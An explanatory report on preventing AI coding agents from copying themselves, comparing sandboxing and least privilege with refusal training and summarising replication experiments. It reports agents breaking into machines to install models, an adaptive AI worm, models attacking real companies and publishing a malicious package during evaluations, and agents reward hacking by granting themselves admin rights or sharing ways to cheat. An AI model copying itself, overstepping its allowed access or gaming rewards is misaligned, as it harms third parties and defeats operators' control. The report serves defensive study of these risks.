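# Preventing AI agents from copying themselves: least-privilege infrastructure compared with refusal training

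## Coding agents, copies and permission: the basic notions

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results, repeating these steps until it finishes the task or gives up. Because it can run commands, it can start programs, which could include another copy of itself. Developers have two broad ways to prevent unapproved copies. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests or actions. Least-privilege infrastructure withholds a permission, credential or network connection that copying requires, so an attempt fails whatever the model does. How much trust either method deserves depends on what counts as a copy and whose approval matters, and researchers have used "self-replication" and related terms for at least five different things.

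### How a coding agent works

A model consists of weights, which are files of numbers produced by training, and anyone who has those files and suitable hardware can run it. A model turns text into more text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes the bare model as having no loop and no memory between calls, so it answers one prompt and stops. The harness is ordinary software around the model that supplies the loop and memory. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own product, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

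Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to a model, usually on a remote server. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The model can therefore act on the machine, including to start a copy, only through tool calls that ordinary software carries out, and a programmer can make that software reject a call. This protection covers only tools that someone has restricted. Codex's sandbox, an environment that confines a program, covers the shell tool that ships with Codex, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers have to enforce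 their own limits.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, which range from about 100 lines, in Mini-SWE-Agent, to a million. Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on a standard coding benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though with different models, so an agent needs very little of that code to work. This makes copying harder to prevent, because a hundred-line harness can be sent through any channel that carries text. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) counts software as a harness only if it includes at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Mini-SWE-Agent meets this requirement with its limits on cost and steps, but neither limit would stop an agent from starting a copy on its first step.

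An agent's commands also run under a user's account on a machine. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that its user could. Conductor, an application that runs coding agents on a developer's computer, tells users that its agents have the full permissions of their account and no sandbox, and that most people have no trouble with this. Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for access that a program has merely because of its account or machine. A developer's account often holds keys to code repositories and cloud services, so an agent that someone started to fix a typo may also be able to rent a server.

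Least privilege is the opposite rule, under which a program gets only the access its present task needs. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, credits it to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. An agent repairing a failing test would get access to that project's files and the program that runs the tests, but not to the cloud account or the production database, and it could not schedule jobs. The agent cannot misuse access it never had, so nobody has to guess how it might go wrong. The hard part is knowing in advance what a task needs. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes one set of defaults: no network access, a sandbox typically limited to the current project folder, and a policy for when the agent must stop and ask.

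### Five things called self-copying

The strictest definition of self-replication includes copying the model's weights. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent putting a complete working replica of itself, with weights, code and runtime environment, onto other machines without human supervision. Such a copy depends on nobody, but it needs powerful hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of copying on several open models and ran the largest on two data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each. Short of a break-in at the company, an agent built on a hosted model such as Claude or GPT cannot copy its weights, because they are stored on the company's servers and the agent on the user's machine only exchanges text with those servers.

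Harness copying is much lighter than weight copying. The agent copies its harness and prompt, and the new instance calls the same hosted model. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) could test hosted models because its tasks involve an agent's own code or program file, not its weights. Its scale starts at copying a file into the current folder, which is hardly self-copying, since nothing new runs. A harness copy that does run needs a key to the model service, which the company can revoke. This gives the company only limited control, though. Bolin mentions that a user can point Codex at any model service with the same interface, so a copy of such a harness doesn't have to use its original supplier.

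An agent may also set up a different model whose weights anyone can download. Air and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and install the open model Qwen there, since neither could move its own weights. Whether the result counts as a copy is debatable, because it has another model's abilities and training, and whatever refusals the first model had learned do not carry over. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it, although the researchers had put a set on the machine where it started. Guarding only the weights of a developer's own model does not stop an agent from installing another one.

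Coding agents routinely launch further instances with the tools they are given. Coding harnesses offer subagents, which work on part of a task in their own context and report back. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a Codex subagent starts only when the user asks for one, and it inherits the current sandbox policy. By default it cannot start subagents of its own, and at most six agent threads stay open at once. Claude Code has more freedom, since Anthropic describes it as delegating whenever a task fits a subagent's description. Its built-in subagents still keep the parent's permission rules, and nesting has a depth limit.

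On a cluster of servers, the equivalent is raising the number of running instances of a service. Zhang and colleagues count this as replication in their load-balancing test, where the agent issues a scaling command and the cluster's own software starts the new instances. This doesn't fit their strict definition well, because the agent does not have to move weights anywhere. They report that more than half of 21 models tended towards uncontrolled replication. In the load-balancing test, this means the agents started too many instances, which is hardly evidence of escape.

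Finally, instructions can spread as text from one agent to another. *SOK* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on agents, calls this the Viral Agent Loop. One agent reads a passage containing instructions, follows them, and writes text that includes those instructions to a shared location. A second agent later retrieves that text. The loop requires no software flaw, because each agent is following instructions with tools it is allowed to use. Air and colleagues treat such prompt worms as a separate threat from models that copy themselves, which seems right because the text can multiply without any increase in the number of running agents.

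### When a copy is unsanctioned

An unsanctioned copy is one that the people responsible for the agent did not authorise, or one that runs where they cannot stop it. Most cases can be settled by asking who authorised the copy, whose resources it uses, and who can stop it. One authorisation can cover several copies, as when a standing limit of six subagents authorises all six, but it has to come from a person with the right to give it. An account's technical ability to start a server is not authorisation, and neither is text in a file the agent read. The answer about resources is mostly useful as evidence for the other two. A copy on a stranger's machine, or on a cloud bill nobody agreed to pay, almost certainly lacks authorisation and is probably hard to shut down.

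An agent might scale a service from 2 instances to 20 under heavy load. The 20 instances are sanctioned if the operator asked for the scaling, owns the cluster and can scale back down with one command. If five would have been enough, the other fifteen waste money and arguably exceed the instruction, but they stay on the operator's machines and under the operator's control. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the task, the agent itself runs as a service on the cluster and must keep response times under 50 milliseconds. They measure an overuse rate, the share of trials in which the agent created more replicas than the task required. Of two models that succeeded in every trial, one had an overuse rate of 0 percent and the other 100 percent.

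The verdict changes if the agent bypasses a ceiling or resists a shutdown. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the same load-balancing task on a cluster with quotas and role-based access controls, which are ceilings of that sort. The 2026 successor, which has the same title, adds a scenario in which an automated process periodically scales services down to reclaim resources. An agent that kept scaling them back up against the operator's wishes would be running copies the operator had tried and failed to stop.

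A build job is harder to classify. Many teams have a server that builds and tests their code after every change, and Anthropic offers a non-interactive mode of Claude Code for such jobs. If the job runs an agent and the agent changes the code, the change may set off the job again. A person authorised the job and the organisation owns the server, but perhaps no one decided that the agent should be able to restart itself. Who wrote the job definition matters most. Someone who wrote it with the loop in mind, and capped the number of runs, has sanctioned each run. If the agent edited the definition so that it would run again, and no one reviewed the edit, it has made an unsanctioned copy even though the organisation owns every machine. The team can still cancel the job once somebody notices it.

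Approving launches one at a time can fail to contain a population of agents even when most requests are refused. Takashita models launching as a branching process in which each agent attempts *b* launches and the harness approves each with probability *p*, so an agent has on average *m* = *bp* successors. Below *m* = 1 the population dies out, and above it the population may grow without limit. With *b* = 8 the threshold is one approval in eight, so a population could keep growing even if a reviewer refused six requests in seven. In Takashita's simulations no population reached 100,000 agents at *m* = 0.9, while 21 percent did at *m* = 1.1. A cap on the total number of launches works whether *m* is above or below 1. The model assumes that approvals are independent, which would not be true of a reviewer who remembers the last refusal. The plain build loop is a special case at *m* = 1, because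 each agent is certain to have exactly one successor, so the loop never multiplies or ends on its own.

When an agent commits its own configuration to a repository, the shared store of a project's code, nothing runs immediately, but harnesses load such files in later sessions. Claude Code reads a project's instruction file at the start of every session, and Anthropic advises teams to keep a project's subagent definitions, which Claude can write, under version control. The next colleague who opens the project with the agent may therefore run a session that an earlier agent helped to shape, on the colleague's machine and under the colleague's account. This is ordinary teamwork if a person reviews the commit, but without review it comes close to instructions spreading as text. Deleting the file afterwards does not remove it from clones that people have already made. Claude Code holds back part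 of a repository's configuration until the user accepts the folder as trusted, but Anthropic notes that non-interactive sessions run without the trust dialog. An unreviewed commit therefore faces fewer checks on the build server than on a colleague's laptop.

### What a lasting copy needs

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, breaks replication across the internet into four abilities: obtaining the weights, deploying onto new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting there while evading human control. AISI draws a one-way conclusion. A model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes each of them separately may still fail at the whole. A defender can use the same asymmetry, since a copy that lacks any one necessary thing does not last. Put so as to cover harness copies too, the needs are:

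- something to copy, either weights or a harness with its prompt
- a machine to run on
- credentials for that machine, and for the model service if the copy relies on a hosted model
- a network path to both
- persistence, meaning some way to keep running, or to start again, after the session ends

The lasting effects of a coding agent's actions are easy to underrate. Takashita had a commercial coding agent list its own 143 tools and sort their effects into ten classes. Six classes would outlast a reset of the agent's working memory: committing to the repository, changing an outside service, publishing, sending messages, scheduling a future run and starting another agent. Removing the tools that reach the network eliminated none of the six. This was one session, and the agent did the sorting, but the point does not depend on the exact count.

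| Need | Controls that act on it | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| Something to copy | Storage of weights where the agent cannot read them | Harness copies; other models with public weights |
| A machine | Sandbox; quota on instances | Instructions that spread to agents already running |
| Credentials | Narrow, short-lived credentials; keys outside the sandbox | Subagents that work under the parent's access |
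| A network path | Allowlist for outbound traffic (egress) | Subagents on the same machine; anything that travels through a permitted service |
| Persistence | Disposable environments; review of commits and scheduled jobs; cap on total launches | Copies already running elsewhere |

A single product may combine several of these. Docker runs a coding agent inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It also keeps the real keys on the host and blocks network requests that its policy does not allow.

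Refusal training has no row in the table because it removes none of the needs. Air and colleagues separate a system's propensity to replicate from its ability to succeed, and refusal training affects the propensity by changing whether the model requests the tool call at all. But sanctioned and unsanctioned copies can look alike from inside a prompt, because the model often lacks information about who wrote the build job, whether it has a cap and who pays for the twenty instances. A quota can be enforced without this information, but it doesn't account for purpose either, so a limit of twenty allows twenty instances whether or not anybody needs them.

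## What agents have copied in tests

When researchers tell agents to copy themselves, the agents now often succeed, at least on laboratory networks with planted security flaws and nobody defending them. In 2025 RepliBench measured only the separate skills that copying needs. In May 2026 researchers published experiments in which agents broke into a machine and set up a working copy of themselves on it. Two more studies that year extended the work to a mixed office network and to household devices.

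### From separate skills to whole copies

RepliBench sorts its tasks into 20 families. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of them. The model had ten attempts at each task, and one success counted as a pass. This rule is generous, since an agent that succeeds on only 7 percent of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

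The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining computing power and money, but worse at setting up a copy on a machine and keeping access to it. The institute found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

In the experiments that followed, agents improved most at setting up the copy. Air and colleagues gave an agent one machine and a single prompt telling it to break into a second machine and install a working model there. The second machine ran a web application that had one planted flaw and contained the machine's login details. A run counted as a success only if the newly installed model answered requests. Claude and GPT installed the open model Qwen3.5 rather than their own weights, while the Qwen models copied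 themselves. In the table, 122B and 27B mean 122 and 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
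| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The headline success rates, 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33 percent for GPT-5.4, exclude runs the model refused. That is the right way to measure ability, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a copy in only about 15 percent of all its runs. The samples are small, but the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be chance, since the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 2 to 18 percent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6.

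Opus 4 took full control of the second machine in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights across in only 8 and got a working model in 2. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs and got a working model in 6. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a working model in 29. The improvement in the Claude models therefore came entirely from the steps after the break-in: moving large files and getting software to run on an unfamiliar machine. Coding agents do similar work every day, so developers who want better coding agents will probably keep improving this ability unintentionally.

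Air and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an older 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70 percent of attempts when it had direct access to the target. I expect the direct-access case to matter more for coding agents than the break-in does.

 An agent that runs under a developer's account may already have access to other servers, in which case it has nothing to break into.

### Copies that make further copies

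Containing a copy is much harder if it can make copies of its own. Air and colleagues tested whether copies could do so by starting another attempt from a machine that an agent had successfully set up, against a target with a different flaw. When refusals are excluded, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working second-generation copy in 9 percent of runs and a third-generation copy in 6 percent. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine through three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one initial prompt and no further human help, although the researchers had set up each machine so that the agent could find the next target. The last copy was still working when they ended the experiment.

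In a branching-process model where each attempt succeeds 9 percent of the time, a copy needs about eleven attempts to leave one successor on average, and the population can grow if copies make more attempts than that. Air and colleagues put one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so eleven attempts would probably fit into a day. The supply of targets is a tighter limit, because each attempt needs a vulnerable machine with enough disk space and a powerful graphics processor (GPU). Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether agents could do it.

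A worm, which is malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, can get around part of this shortage if some of its copies use a model on another machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a worm for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It installs an open model on machines with a suitable GPU. On weaker machines it installs only the harness, which sends its queries to a model on one of the stronger machines. The worm therefore combines weight copies with harness copies, and no company can stop it by revoking a key, because the model runs on stolen hardware.

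Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines with common real-world security flaws, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. In seven days without human help, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. Older worms such as WannaCry, from 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they targeted stopped them. This worm worked out an attack for each machine. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended.

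These results are weaker evidence about coding agents than Air and colleagues' are. Guan and colleagues designed their harness for the purpose, with specialised prompts, a memory for discoveries and guidance on attacks, and they say it makes up for much of what a small model doesn't know. Air and colleagues ran their Qwen models in general-purpose coding harnesses, including Codex. The worm is better evidence of what a skilled attacker could build than of what an ordinary coding agent would manage if it misbehaved.

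### Smaller models and cheaper machines

Both studies relied on GPUs, which most household and office devices lack. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether copies could run on much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, reported three main experiments that together cover most of the steps of self-replication but don't combine them into one system.

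In the first experiment, researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 300-token command takes about 13 minutes. According to the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), the researchers set up the boxes themselves. The experiment therefore shows that such hardware can run a model, but not that an agent could install one there.

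In the second experiment, which tested installation, a model with 9 billion parameters got another small model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Fixed instructions would probably fail on at least some of these because each type needs different software, whereas an agent can read the error messages and try something else. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

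The third experiment came closest to self-copying. Zhou and Freeman connected eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, put them behind a firewall and told agents to spread across them. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not combine them. As The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. It installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on those devices. On the strict definition, then, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, and switching off its server would presumably have stopped the spread.

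Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Saxton's own trial shows that the smallest models are still far from that point. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, the same amount as one TV box, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

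Even a very large infection of such devices would provide little computing power. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate for Kimwolf, a network of more than 2 million hijacked devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. Split into groups of 15, the devices could run about 133,000 instances of the model, with a combined output similar to that of 40 data-centre processors. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. The worry is that the infection would be hard to remove, because there would be no central machine to switch off.

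### How realistic the tests were

Security experts have criticised both Palisade's experiments and Anthropic's for making the task too easy. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that Palisade's agent had performed fairly standard intrusion steps. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "more a worm with a planner attached". Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's researchers had launched the agents with their own software, told them to spread and left the target machines without a login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the missing login and treat their result as an upper bound on real-world success.

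Kurtzer is right that the October experiment did not demonstrate self-replication. Air and colleagues' Qwen runs did, because the model that broke in was also the one that ended up running on the target. The absolute success rates in those runs can fairly be questioned because the flaws were planted. Air and colleagues concede that their targets had no firewall for web traffic and no intrusion detection, and that real applications rarely expose login details in this way. But the flaws don't explain the improvement, since Opus 4 broke in every time and still almost always failed to produce a copy.

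Size is another objection. Qwen3.5-122B's files come to about 119 GB, and the experts told Live Science that moving so much data across a monitored company network would attract attention. Watkins thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present. Nolan notes that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, which would take up about 5,000 GB at the same storage per parameter as Qwen3.5-122B.

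Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine where people run AI models, and that a copy takes under an hour while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. This is reasonable for a company with its own GPU servers, but much less so for an ordinary office, where a 119 GB transfer would stand out and the model would have no suitable hardware to run on. The size objection also weakens as models shrink. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 4 GB, and a harness copy needs almost no space.

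The researchers reply mainly by pointing to the trend: success rose from 6 to 81 percent between Claude models released nine months apart. Casanova-Mazet agrees that this trajectory is what is new, and it would be unwise to rely on today's agents being bad at installing models. But the trend was measured on easy targets, so it doesn't show how often agents would succeed on a network that people are actively defending. None of the three 2026 studies tested its agents against defenders who were trying to find and remove the copies, so the experts' most important objection remains unanswered.

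### Which needs of a copy are within reach

Tests show most clearly that agents can supply one of the five things a lasting copy needs, a model to copy. Open models can copy their own weights, and hosted models can install an open model. Agents can also take over a machine and find credentials for it if the machine is poorly protected and has suitable hardware. The evidence that they can obtain machines honestly, by earning money and renting them, is weaker because it comes from RepliBench's separate, simplified tasks.

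The researchers, however, supplied the network path by connecting the machines, and the agents did not have to get past a limit on outbound traffic to reach the first target. Persistence has hardly been tested. The worm's copies lasted up to seven days on a network where nobody was removing them, and Air and colleagues stopped their longest chain after three hops. Infrastructure can deny agents both a network path and persistence, so the success rates do not show how often agents would escape a well-configured sandbox.

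The chance that an agent makes an unsanctioned copy on its own initiative is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. These experiments instruct the agent to try, so they estimate only its chance of success, and only for easy targets. The chance that it tries unprompted may be very small, and Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. But a person who wants copies can ask for them, and then the chance that the agent tries depends mainly on whether the model refuses.

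## Refusal training

Refusal training changes a model's weights but not the agent's access. It therefore prevents self-copying only if the model refuses every time, including in situations its developers did not anticipate in training.

### How developers train refusals

A model trained only to continue text does not reliably refuse requests. Developers usually start by collecting example requests with good replies, some of which are refusals, and adjusting the model's weights to make those replies more probable. The model generalises to requests it has never seen, which makes the method practical but its limits hard to predict.

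In preference training, people, or another model working from written principles, choose the better of two replies to the same request. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score replies. In the usual formula, the probability that reply A beats reply B is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. The developers then train the original model to produce replies that score highly. Comparisons can also make a model less cautious, as when raters prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal.

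In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This suits agents because the score can cover a whole sequence of commands. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes making an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Such tasks need not mention copying, because an agent that has learned to accept these obstacles should also be more likely to accept a quota on instances.

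### Requests, steps, prompts and classifiers

When a model refuses a request, it makes a single decision with the whole request in view. Air and colleagues counted refusals of this kind. Declining a step inside a long task is harder. The user may have asked for something harmless, and the agent finds halfway through that the next useful command is one it should not run. It has to notice this every time, without a warning in the request. One of the Claude runs described below took 1,881 actions. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of running such a command at each step, independently each time, it would do so at least once in 85 percent of runs of that length.

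The agent also becomes less likely to follow an instruction as it does more work after receiving it. Anthropic replayed that run from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

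Two other controls often get credit for what looks like refusal. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the harness puts ahead of the user's request. It changes behaviour without changing the weights. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests, replies or proposed commands and blocks some of them, whatever the main model was willing to do. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses one to check each proposed action that no explicit rule already allows. The three controls fare differently when an agent makes a copy:

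| Control | Copy of the weights | Harness copy that calls a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Keeps it, unless someone alters the weights | Keeps it only if the copy calls the same model |
| System prompt | Loses it, unless the agent copies the prompt too | Keeps it if the agent copies the prompt |
| Classifier run by the model's developer | Loses it | Keeps it only while the copy uses that developer's service |

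### The case for training

The strongest argument for refusal training is that it is present wherever the model's weights run, while a sandbox protects only one environment and must be built correctly. This matters most where there is no sandbox, as for Conductor's users. Zhang and colleagues point out that individual developers and small teams often give agents direct control of a cluster without the access rules a large company would have. In such cases, the model's refusal to copy itself may be the only control.

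Unlike a quota, training can also account for the purpose of copying. In the load-balancing test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten trials expanded its service to exactly the three instances the task required. An operator could have set a quota at that number only by knowing it in advance.

### Copying under operational pressure

That result comes from a study that tested whether agents make too many copies when nobody mentions copying. Zhang and colleagues ran 18 models in 21 configurations, testing three of the models both with and without explicit reasoning. Each agent could run commands on the cluster and consult a record of its earlier ones. They ran each configuration ten times in each of two scenarios. In the load-balancing scenario, they prompted the agent to bring its load back to a healthy level. In the other, they prompted the agent to keep its service available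 while an automated process kept shutting down its instances to reclaim resources.

Any new running instance of the service counted as a replica. For an open model, the replica included another copy of the weights. For a hosted model, it included only the agent's software and settings, and the new instance called the same company's model.

In load balancing, 14 of the 21 configurations created more replicas than necessary in at least one trial, and 11 did under the shutdowns. The headline finding that more than half of the agents tended towards uncontrolled replication is a generous reading of these counts, because they include configurations that created too many replicas in only one of ten trials. Only seven configurations created too many in at least half of their load-balancing trials, and eight did in at least half of their trials under the shutdowns.

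The change between scenarios is more worrying than the totals. Claude Sonnet 4 never overshot in load balancing but did so in 90 percent of trials under the shutdowns, while Qwen-2.5-72B's rate fell from 100 percent to zero. A model's restraint in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its restraint in another. The second scenario, which Zhang and colleagues describe as survival pressure, is weak evidence that the models wanted to survive. The prompt told each agent to take "appropriate measures to ensure uninterrupted service availability", and the scoring counted a new, separate deployment as completing the task. An agent that made one was following its instructions but going against the cluster's evident policy. That is still a failure of judgement, and it could realistically happen in practice because operators do write such instructions.

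An explicit prohibition reduced replication in some models. When the load-balancing prompt forbade the agent to consume cluster resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating and OpenAI's o4-mini went from nine trials out of ten to two. Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, still replicated in nine out of ten. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but in their results Claude Sonnet 4 replicated in all ten trials despite the rule. They also argue that threatening an agent with shutdown can override such a rule, citing a rise in o4-mini's replication rate from 20 to 30 percent, which is a difference of one trial.

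Zhang and colleagues found that explicit reasoning made agents more restrained. In load balancing, Qwen3-8B overshot in 50 percent of trials with reasoning and 70 percent without, while Qwen3-32B overshot in 80 percent with reasoning and 100 percent without. Each gap is two trials out of ten, so chance could easily explain either. The suggested mechanism is still plausible, because after scaling from one instance to two, Qwen3-8B with reasoning considered whether the new instance had started and checked before adding more. Without reasoning, it tended to escalate immediately. Under the shutdowns, the paper gives contradictory overuse rates for Qwen3-32B in two places, although the per-trial averages again favour reasoning.

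### How prompts, training and hard tasks change behaviour

OpenAI measured a larger effect after July 2026, when agents in its cybersecurity tests escaped their sandbox through a shared software service and broke into Hugging Face. It then built a test of how readily a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure during similar exercises. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the production harness and system prompt instead of the lighter, generic prompts used for research models. In its August report, OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, and does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt.

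This happened without any change to the weights, so much of the restraint that users see in a finished product may come from the text and software around the model. A copy running without that text and software would lose that restraint. The result also means that operators can improve restraint with little effort by writing a careful system prompt.

Training sometimes encouraged models to cross boundaries. OpenAI reviewed the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before acting, and found that out-of-bounds probing of the environment had increased during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the break-in. Some training tasks could not be solved in the intended way. In one, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface could not set one, so the agent gave itself administrator rights and used them to change the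 time. OpenAI reports that the model received a positive reward in cases like this, which would have taught it to ignore boundaries.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the link to break-ins. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models could cheat in. Anthropic later found that a model trained this way attacked in 38 percent of runs in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while eight production models never did. Flawed environments are also common. During a freeze of about a month in spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems such as cheating opportunities, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

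Impossible tasks had a similar effect during testing. OpenAI's exercise had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 were 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of those discussed on a message board that the agents had improvised to share ways of cheating. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. More reasoning may have helped Qwen3-8B to pause, but on an impossible task it also gives an agent more time to find a way round the rules.

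### Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard its released models, so the runs tested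 the models' safety training without those safeguards.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and when the model could not get into the target, it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model identified the system as real in its reasoning but continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

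Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

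During an exercise, an internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later found that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that this target was real, and stopped without being told to.

None of the models copied itself or deliberately tried to escape. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped.

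The September assessment withdrew much of that reassurance. Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. When the researchers replayed the moment at which the internal model had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43 percent of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have continued indefinitely.

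### Mistaken beliefs and missing exits

Whether a model refuses depends on what it believes its situation to be, and the September analysis suggests that these models interpreted their situation in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without the earlier context. These instances judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so for about 1 percent. Stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs of a real system raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45 percent of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the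 public internet deterred it from uploading the package by the original route.

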